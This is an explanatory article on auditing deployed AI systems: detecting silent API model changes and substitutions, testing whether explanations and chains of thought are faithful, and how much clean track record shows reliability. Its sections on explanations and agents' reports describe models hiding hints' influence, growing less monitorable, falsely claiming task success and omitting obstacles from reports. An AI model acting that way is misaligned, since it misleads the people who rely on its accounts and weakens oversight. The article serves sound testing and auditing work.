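Long answers are rarely identical, so comparing them requires a measure of partial similarity. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare two texts position by position and count the mismatches. Their test, the maximum mean discrepancy, in effect calculates:

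difference = similarity among old answers + similarity among new answers − 2 × similarity between old and new answers

Each term is an average over pairs of answers. If the system has not changed, old answers resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on services that return nothing else. But text varies so much from run to run that detecting a subtle change can take many answers.

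### Tracking the probability of one word

Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These contain much more information than the one token that the software happens to draw. The method that Chauvin and colleagues developed uses them as follows:

1. Send the prompt "x" ten times, request one token of output each time, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the service returns.
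2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability for each date. Find the size of the change for each token, then average these changes over all the tokens.
4. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance would produce a change that large.

For example, if the average log probability of one token goes from −0.50 to −0.56 and that of another from −1.20 to −1.10, the changes are 0.06 and 0.10, and the result of the third step is their average, 0.08. Each token's log probability has to be averaged because rounding makes it fluctuate even when the model is the same, so a test that required identical numbers would produce constant false alarms.

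To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They gave some a little extra training, deleted some weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by the chance that it would give a higher result for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Tracking probabilities scored 0.915, rerunning 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670.

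The margins of error for tracking probabilities and rerunning questions overlap, so there is only weak evidence that tracking probabilities is more accurate. But it is much cheaper. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

The main drawback is limited access to probabilities. Only 23% of the 710 services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

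### Prompts that nearly produce a tie

Near ties between words make a model's answers vary at temperature zero. They can also reveal a change in the model, because even a tiny change can put one word clearly ahead and make the other disappear from the answers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a method called B3IT, which needs only the text of the answers. B3IT sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding makes near ties fairly common, although exact ties ought to be extremely rare. B3IT then sends five of the kept prompts 50 times each to establish the normal mixture of answers, and sends each of them three more times at every later check.

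A check this small can easily mislead if it uses only one prompt. If two words are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000, so averaging over several prompts makes the test much more dependable. Rounding can still cause false alarms, since a change in how busy the service is might change which of two nearly tied words the model picks.

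In a test on nine open models, B3IT scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing scored 0.88 when run at temperature zero, which was better than in the earlier study, but it cost $67 a year.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost of hourly checks for a year | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 100 algebra questions | Answers and an answer key | $332 | 0.88 |
| Model equality testing, original settings | Answers only | $146 | 0.67 |
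| Model equality testing, temperature zero | Answers only | $67 | 0.88 |
| Tracking one token's probabilities | Probabilities, which 23% of services returned | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| B3IT | Answers, and prompts that nearly tie | $2.20 | 0.90 |

The scores come from two studies with different sets of models, so small differences between scores mean little. The scores also don't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on how large a change the tester requires before raising an alarm. Requiring only a small change catches more real changes but also flags more harmless fluctuations.

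The two cheap methods can often detect a single step of extra training, but a change that small may make no practical difference to a contract review. Of the methods in the table, only rerunning questions with known answers shows whether accuracy went up or down, and only on those questions.

### What monitoring of real services found

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them affecting open models. Anyone can download a fixed copy of an open model, but a customer who uses it through a service still depends on how the provider runs it.

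The researchers could not determine which suspected changes were real. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, and two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

An unimportant change can set off an alarm. For example, on a service run by the provider Chutes, the output tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think the cause was probably a superficial change in how the software converts numbers into text.

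The B3IT team monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One had a public explanation, an announcement by the provider Together AI that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. A customer who had tested the old model would need to test the new one, though it could well have been better at the customer's work.

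Eight changes in that time would be about 2.4 per service per year, compared with 0.86 in the earlier study. The two studies used different services, methods and thresholds, so the higher rate does not show that changes have become more common. The results also do not measure changes in products built on these services. The Claude Code problems of 2026, for example, did not affect the API, so monitoring the API would have missed them.

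### Is this the system that someone tested?

A test result is useful only if people can tell which system it describes. A security report on conventional software can identify a program by a code calculated from the program's contents, which anyone with a copy can check. A name such as "GPT-4o" does not identify a system this precisely, because the provider can change the system without changing the name.

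*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a claim about a system "bound" if later users can reliably tell which configuration it describes, and "unbound" if they can't. An auditor may correctly report that an AI contract reviewer found 95% of renewal clauses in July, but the claim is unbound if customers in October can't tell whether they are using the system the auditor tested.

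One possible solution is the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI includes with some API responses and describes as identifying the configuration that handled the request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes from six GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 model names, sending the same prompt from the same account with the same settings every time. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code appeared in more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Dated snapshots, which are supposed to stay fixed, also returned dozens.

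The fingerprints are therefore little use for confirming that a system is the one an auditor tested. But a new fingerprint doesn't show that the model changed, since it might reflect only a different type of chip or a software update. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes on any of the 19 OpenAI services they tracked in 2025, including one of the same GPT-4o snapshots. Their threshold for detecting a change was high and they did not cover the same dates, but their result suggests that fingerprints may vary a great deal while the model's behaviour stays much the same.

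Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two better ways to identify a system. One is cryptographic attestation, in which the provider runs the model in a secure part of the hardware that signs each answer and certifies which weights and settings produced it. Customers can then verify the configuration without seeing the weights. This would be strong evidence, but it requires special hardware and the provider's cooperation, and customers would still have to trust the provider to set it up honestly.

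The alternative is for outsiders to record a model's typical behaviour and compare later answers with that record. Providers don't have to cooperate, but the comparison gives only a probability that the model is unchanged. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep those answers the same. Neither approach shows that a system is good, because a system verified as unchanged can still have the faults it had on the day of the audit.

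### Cheaper substitutes and harmless differences

Many customers reach models through intermediaries, which could save money by secretly sending some requests to a cheaper model. Treating every difference in output as evidence of cheating would implicate honest companies too, because they run the same model at different temperatures, with their own added instructions, or with settings that discourage repetition.

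Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to distinguish a different model from a change in legitimate settings, such as temperature. Their method needs a local copy of the model that the service claims to use. The local copy scores each answer from the service by how improbable its words are compared with text that the model would typically write. A different temperature tends to shift all the scores together, so the researchers find the temperature that best cancels out this shift. An answer from another model should still stand out as unusual. They count the unusual answers and raise an alarm only if there are more than they would expect under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

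On 26 services that the researchers classified as honest, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated services that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, the chance of detection on long answers never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the substitute.

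Mei and colleagues also recalibrated two older methods, model equality testing and one that *DiFR* attributes to Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate the same legitimate settings. The second method compares each answer from a service with about 100 from a local copy of the model. If both use the same model, the service's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the local ones. With 200 requests, neither method detected 10% substitution in the main tests. The comparison is not independent, because Mei and colleagues adapted the methods themselves, but it shows how much sensitivity a test can lose when it has to allow for legitimate differences.

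Outsiders cannot run a local copy of models such as Claude and GPT-6, because the weights are secret. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a suspect service with the developer's official one. The method uses five simple questions, which the model answers by choosing from a set of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models differ surprisingly in which options they prefer. Suppose the official service chooses "7" in 600 of 1,000 answers and the suspect service chooses it in 20 of 50. A difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 comparisons. The method combines the evidence from all five questions.

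The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, treating every other model as a possible substitute. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they reported. For those four, the method distinguished the real model from the substitutes more than 99.5% of the time on average. These figures are for services that replaced the model completely. The researchers tested partial substitution only in simulations based on stored answers.

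This method is much worse at telling a substitute from a harmless difference. When the researchers kept the same model but made minor changes to its instructions or settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the audits for each change. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. The researchers acknowledge that their test alone cannot establish why the answers differ. A failed audit would therefore be a good reason to ask the company for an explanation, but not enough to accuse it of fraud.

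### Using the tests together

If its vendor allows short, direct requests to the reviewer, a legal department could run a cheap method such as B3IT every day, and run the more expensive test on contracts with known answers only when B3IT raises an alarm. If the reviewer scores about the same as before on a large enough test, the department can keep using it, whatever changed in the underlying system. If it scores better overall, the lawyers should still check its results on the kinds of contract they rely on it to review, because an average can hide negative flips.

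The department also needs to run the contract test when there has been no alarm, because a very short prompt may not reveal a fault that affects only forty-page documents, and a test of the underlying model can't detect a change in the vendor's scaffold. If complaints continue while the scores stay steady, the lawyers' standards could have risen, or the test could be leaving out whatever they are complaining about. To help find out which, the department can ask the lawyers to judge old and new reviews without knowing the dates.

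## What explanations of reasoning can and cannot show

Testing a system on hundreds of contracts takes time and measures only its average performance. An explanation comes with each answer and takes little effort to get, so people may treat it as a quicker way to decide whether to trust the system. Language models can explain themselves in a chain of thought, written before the answer, or in a justification written afterwards. The model produces both by drawing one word after another, as it does with any other text. A chain of thought can affect the answer because it is part of the passage the model is continuing, whereas a justification comes too late to do so. Either may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe what produced the answer.

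Suppose a bank uses an AI system to advise its loan officers. An applicant earns £3,000 a month and pays £1,350 a month towards existing debts. The system recommends refusal and explains that her debt payments take up 45% of her income, above the bank's limit of 40%. The explanation might help a loan officer in three ways, each of which needs its own test:

| What the explanation might do | Test | In the loan case |
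|---|---|---|
| Let the reader check this answer | Compare each fact and step with the file and the rules | Recalculate the 45% and look up the limit |
| Let the reader predict answers to similar questions | Ask for predictions with and without the explanation, then run the system | Predict the recommendation if her payments were £1,500 |
| Show that the same reasons are at work each time | Add something that changes the answer and see whether the explanation mentions it | Add a manager's opinion to the file |

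### Checking one decision

The officer can divide £1,350 by £3,000 and look up the limit. If both figures are right, refusal is the correct decision under the bank's rules, whatever led the system to recommend it. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still be useful. Mathematicians can likewise check the steps of a model's proof without knowing how the model found them.

This works only if the explanation contains something to check. An officer can't recalculate "her finances suggest a high risk". It also works better for refusals than for approvals if the bank requires applicants to meet every rule. One broken rule justifies a refusal, but an explanation for an approval could be accurate in every line and still omit the rule that the applicant breaks. The officer could confirm the approval only by redoing most of the assessment herself, just as confirming that a contract has no renewal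 clause requires reading the contract.

Checking one decision doesn't show that a system treats applicants alike. Suppose it rejects one applicant and explains that her debts take up 45% of her income, which is over the limit. It then approves a man whose debts take up the same share of his income, and explains that he has had the same job for twelve years. Both explanations may be true. Only someone who compares the two files will notice that the system applied the limit to one applicant and not the other.

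### Predicting similar decisions

If the 40% limit determines the system's recommendations, an officer who knows about the limit should be able to predict them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of predictability counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the second answer is right, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model handles such questions.

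They measure this with a score called precision:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

A version of the loan application with debt payments of £1,500 would count, because the explanation implies refusal, but one with £900 would not, because the applicant might still be refused under another rule.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. People used the models' explanations to predict their answers to related questions, and were right about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% of the time for GPT-4. Chains of thought were not clearly better than justifications written after the answer. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then said that pork belly was not hard to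 find there.

The study did not measure how well people could have predicted the answers without the explanations. If a system refuses 80% of applicants, an officer who always predicts refusal will be right 80% of the time and will have learned nothing from its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a design that avoids this problem. The predictor sees the original question and answer both times, but the explanation only the second time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

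gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an officer correctly predicts 80 of 100 recommendations without explanations and 86 with them, she has gained 6 out of a possible 20, for a score of 30%. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made her predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets. The two cases in a pair usually differed in only one or two details. Some tasks resembled a loan decision, such as judging from a short description whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five AI models acted as predictors, and every tested model's explanations helped them, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those that other models wrote for the same answers,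 even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider could not work out.

However, even the largest gain was only slightly more than a third of the possible improvement. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

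In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education as when they didn't. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs relevant facts, rather than attempts to hide social bias. This doesn't show that the answers were unbiased, because a model that openly relied on race could still have perfectly predictable answers.

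The score also mixes faithfulness with repeatability, because each model answered each question only once. If a system refuses a borderline applicant on 70% of runs, nobody can expect to predict a single run with more than 70% accuracy, even from a completely faithful explanation. Testers could separate faithfulness from repeatability by running each case several times.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and AI predictors. They gave participants 50 questions and seven variations of each. For example, one variation changed "car" to "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. People predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately when they could read its explanations. Explanations from three models raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker AI predictor but only 15 for a stronger one,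 which had less room to improve. Similarly, an officer who already knows the bank's system well may learn less from its explanations than a new colleague would.

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a long document such as a contract review, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by whether it narrows down the possible outputs. If an AI contract reviewer explains that it flags every clause that could extend an agreement, a lawyer should be able to predict that its next review will mention any renewal clause.

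### Finding out whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Suppose the loan applicant pays off her car. Her debt payments fall to 38% of her income, and the system recommends approval. The bank then adds one line to her file: "Branch manager's view: decline." The system now recommends refusal and explains that 38% leaves little room for unexpected costs. The figure was the same when the system recommended approval, so it cannot explain the change. If the system reliably approves the original file and refuses the altered one, the manager's view changed the recommendation and the explanation omits it.

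Researchers have used such inserted hints to test faithfulness for several years. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, without mentioning them in their reasoning. Young also reports that researchers at Anthropic gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint in 2025. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length did not indicate a more faithful explanation.

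Young extended the test to 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. When hints changed the answer, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged them ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Hints that encouraged models to agree with someone were acknowledged 53.9% of the time, among the lowest rates for any kind of hint. If a bank's files contain managers' opinions, a model may therefore follow those opinions without acknowledging them in its chain of thought.

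A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it could also arise partly because final answers usually leave out much of the reasoning. Either way, an officer who sees only the final answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

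Random variation can also make a faithful system look unfaithful. Suppose a system refuses a borderline application on 30% of runs without the manager's line and on 90% of runs with it. A tester who makes one run without the line and one with it may see an approval turn into a refusal and conclude that the line caused the change. But if the line only ever pushes the system towards refusal, a third of the refusals with the line would have happened without it. An explanation that didn't mention the line could be accurate in those cases. Young's study had 41,832 runs in total, which works out at one run per model for each version of a question. The temperature was zero, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

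A hint test can expose an unfaithful explanation, but it can't establish that explanations are faithful in general. A system that admits the manager's opinion influenced it might still fail to mention that the applicant's postcode did too. Mayne and colleagues also object that these tests will become uninformative as better models stop following the hints. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

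Testers can also alter the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. They found that the influence of the written reasoning varied considerably between tasks. In the loan case, a tester could change "45%" to "25%" in the system's reasoning and let the system finish. If it still recommended refusal, the percentage was probably not the deciding factor.

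Explanations can also be tested without hints, by asking contradictory questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically opposed questions and supported it with different reasoning each time. An officer could ask whether Ms Ahmed is a safer borrower than Mr Brown, and then whether Mr Brown is safer than Ms Ahmed. If the system answers "yes" to both, citing her income the first time and his long employment the second, at least one set of reasons did not come from a stable comparison of the two applicants.

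Repeating a request can also expose inconsistent explanations. Suppose the system refuses the first application on ten runs, citing debt on six of them and a short employment history on the other four. The decision is consistent, but the bank can't confidently tell the applicant what she needs to change. If all ten runs cited debt, that would be more reassuring, though all ten explanations could still leave out the same influence on the decision.

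Reading a model's reasoning may become a less useful safeguard as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers can detect problems in its behaviour less easily. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

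### Why convincing explanations can mislead

Explanations can also make people too willing to accept an answer. Bansal and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers without raising accuracy.

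Accepting more recommendations can be beneficial if the system is right often enough. Suppose the bank's system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and explanations raise the officers' acceptance of both right and wrong ones from 70% to 85%. The officers accept 12 more right recommendations and 3 more wrong ones. With the £100 gain and £900 loss from the contract example, the bank loses another £1,500. It would gain only if the system were right more than 90% of the time. Either way, the explanations would not have helped the officers tell good advice from bad, because they raised acceptance of both equally.

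People's impressions of an explanation are also a poor guide to how the model will answer other questions. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate explanations for factual accuracy and logical coherence, and compared the ratings with how well each explanation predicted the model's other answers. The correlation was 0.012, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Disagreement between the raters doesn't explain this, because their ratings correlated with one another at 0.388.

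This creates a problem for developers who train models on users' approval, because such training may make explanations more persuasive without making them more informative, just as it made GPT-4o more flattering. An officer can partly protect herself by testing an explanation. She could recalculate one of its figures, for example, or use it to predict the system's recommendation for a slightly different application and then run that application through the system.

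### Agents' reports of their own work

When an agent finishes a task, it usually reports what it did. The loan system might report that it checked an applicant's payslips, updated her file and emailed her the decision. This report is another piece of text that the model has produced, though the officer may mistake it for a record of events. The bank's own systems record whether the agent opened the payslips and sent the email.

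A small test in September 2026 shows how far an agent's report can differ from the actual result. An independent developer gave two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, four tasks to carry out in a web browser, with 20 runs per model and task. Before each run, the developer set a condition that the web page had to meet at the end and did not show it to the agent. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time. On the other three tasks, 91 of the 120 runs failed while the agent reported success. Another five reached the step limit without a conclusion, and no agent reported failure in any run.

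In 160 runs, the agents claimed success 155 times, and 64 of those claims (41%) were correct. Every agent that reached a conclusion claimed success, so the claims could not distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, often failed at the login task by logging itself back out. In its reasoning, it correctly inferred from a "Logout" link that it had logged in, but it then clicked the link. It cited the "Login" link that replaced it as evidence of success. The model failed on 34 of 89 runs.

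The test is too small to show how often agents in general misreport their work. One person designed it, wrote the software, ran it and analysed the results, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. It included no leading models. The results also depended heavily on the situation. When the developer cut off Mistral Small's session halfway through the login task, the model reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. An obvious obstacle may be easier for an agent to report than a subtle mistake that leaves the page looking normal.

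OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less reliable at explaining what it had done during a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or hadn't taken. In the same tests, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks.

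The next release did not fully solve the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that both new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Such omissions can be hard to spot because everything in the report may be true. For example, an agent could correctly report that it had assessed an application but not mention that it couldn't open one of the payslips.

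The bank should therefore decide before a run what counts as success, then check for it without relying on the agent's report. If the agent had to email the applicant, for instance, the officer can look in the sent folder. She can still save time by using the report to decide where to look, especially when the agent acknowledges a problem in it.

### Using explanations alongside a track record

An explanation is most useful in a case that the track record doesn't cover. Suppose the bank's system has made the right recommendation for 970 of 1,000 applicants paid in pounds, and the next applicant is paid 3,000 euros a month. The record gives the officer little evidence about how the system handles foreign currencies. If the explanation shows the salary as £3,000, she can catch the mistake before it does any harm. If it shows the salary correctly converted, she has checked one important step,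 but the system may still mishandle the applicant's foreign debts.

Explanations can also suggest what to test next. If several of them mention the length of an applicant's employment, the bank can change only that detail in a set of old applications and see how the recommendations change. This would show how much that detail affects the recommendations, even if the system's explanations are misleading.

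But an explanation can't show how often the system fails. To learn how far it can rely on the explanations, the bank would also need a record of how often their facts were correct and how often they led officers to the right prediction. It would have to restart both records after an update, because a new version could make the same recommendations for different reasons, or change its recommendations while still giving the same reasons.

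## How much evidence shows that a system is dependable

A good track record justifies relying on a system only if it is long enough. An AI contract reviewer that fails on one contract in twenty still has an 8% chance of getting 50 right in a row, so 50 correct reviews may make lawyers more confident in it than they should be.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails on each contract with probability p, and the contracts are independent, its chance of handling n contracts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

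(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives np ≈ 3, or

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean contracts, the lawyers can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3%. Working backwards gives the length of the record they need:

| Reliability to show | Clean contracts needed | Time at 20 contracts a week |
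|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1.5 weeks |
| 99% | 299 | 15 weeks |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 2.9 years |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 288 years |

A lawyer also has to check whether each review was right, at about £100 per review. Showing 99% reliability would therefore cost about £30,000, and showing 99.9% about £300,000.

The test also often rejects good systems. A reviewer that is right 99.5% of the time has half the permitted failure rate, yet it would review 299 contracts without a failure only 22% of the time. A department that wants a fair chance of approving a good product needs to allow some failures and test more contracts. To show 99% reliability, it needs to test 473 contracts if the reviewer fails on one and 628 if it fails on two.

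The lawyers have to choose the number of test contracts in advance. If they plan for 299 and extend the test to 473 only when a failure occurs, a reviewer with a 1% failure rate gets two chances to pass. This raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

### Ten runs of one contract are not ten contracts

It would be much easier to collect 30 contracts and run the reviewer ten times on each. If all 300 runs succeed, the formula seems to show 99% reliability. But if the reviewer behaves like agent A, whose runs of a task always agree, the repeat runs add no evidence, and 30 contracts are only enough to show about 90%.

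Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this. Results that belong together, such as several answers to one question, form a cluster, and the calculation has to allow for how closely they agree. With k runs of every task, the correction multiplies the standard error by roughly

√(1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between runs of the same task. Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 80% of the 300 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points for each. That is right for B, whose runs have no correlation. A's runs are perfectly correlated, so its true margin is √10 times as wide, or 14 points.

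Miller measured the effect on real tests of Anthropic's models. One reading test asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Correcting for this tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The correction multiplied the standard error by 1.9 for a set of mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and by only 1.1 for another reading test.

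*evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for these calculations, attributes the threefold figure to repeated sampling of the same item. Miller's figure comes from different questions about the same passage. The same correction works for both, but testers have to measure its size for their own tasks.

Extra runs of each task make an average score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, the tasks range evenly from impossible to certain. Running each task twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. A department that can make only 300 runs and wants to know the overall success rate should therefore use 300 different contracts, running each once. It needs repeated runs only to find out whether failures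 recur.

Setting the temperature to zero for the test doesn't solve the problem either. Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the system at that setting, because it changes the system's behaviour and can turn variation between runs into larger differences between tasks.

Different tasks can also be related without the tester noticing. If all 299 contracts came from one supplier's template, they might be little better as evidence than one contract. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined this problem for a nuclear power plant's protection system. They found that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because related tests can all succeed even when the software's true failure rate is unacceptably high.

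### Where testing runs out

Safety engineers knew the limits of failure-free test records long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that is allowed a failure probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

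Fixing faults during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a small program one by one, and extended the trend. The program would have reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rest take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

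Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from a different direction. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), they asked what someone with no previous opinion of a program should believe after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. They calculated that the chance of its running for a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only one half. After 299 clean contract reviews, the lawyers would have roughly even odds that the next 299 will also be clean. This is compatible with the 95% limit, since a reviewer that fails on average once in 400 contracts is within that limit and has roughly even odds of completing 299 reviews without a failure.

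People can be more confident than testing alone allows if they have other evidence, such as a simple design or a proof, but most of their confidence then has to come from that evidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer wants to show that a program will probably run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. To reach that conclusion after the test, the engineer must essentially have believed it beforehand.

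Combining several systems improves reliability less than it seems to. If two contract reviewers each miss 1% of renewal clauses and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one clause in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because the same inputs were difficult for all of them. Two language models might well both misread a badly scanned page.

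*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two authors, found their basic message still valid. It rejected the common belief that their earlier work had set a fixed limit on what anyone can show. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, so the doubt shifted to whether the testing software and the program that marks the results could be trusted. AI testers face the same problem. A company could run its AI contract reviewer 300,000 times over a weekend, but if a language model marks the results and overlooks the same clauses as the reviewer, the test record will wrongly show no errors.

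These limits are manageable for most office work. A department that breaks even at 90% needs 29 contracts reviewed without error, and one that needs 99% can gather enough evidence in a few months. The limits matter for systems that act alone where a failure could be disastrous. The Princeton researchers consider 99.9% to 99.999% necessary for such work. The department could barely check the lower figure by hand, and the higher one is far out of reach. Engineers often avoid the problem by relying less on the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety mechanism. The legal department's equivalent might be a plain text search for "renew", which would catch many of the reviewer's omissions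 with almost no effort.

### What carries over after an update

When the vendor replaces the model, the lawyers strictly have no clean contracts for the new version. To use the old version's results as evidence about the new one, they have to make an assumption, and some assumptions are much safer than others.

Even a repair after a failure, the smallest kind of update, raises the question of whether to keep the system's old record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start again, though starting again may seem more cautious. With the simple counts used here, which option is more conservative depends on when the failure occurred. If it was on the 50th contract,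 keeping the record requires 423 more clean contracts to reach a total of 473, whereas starting again requires 299. If it was on the 250th, keeping the record requires only 223 more. A careful department would choose whichever option requires more clean contracts.

Neither course protects against a repair that makes the software less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit, and that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. They also cite evidence that in some large systems, after years of repairs, another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

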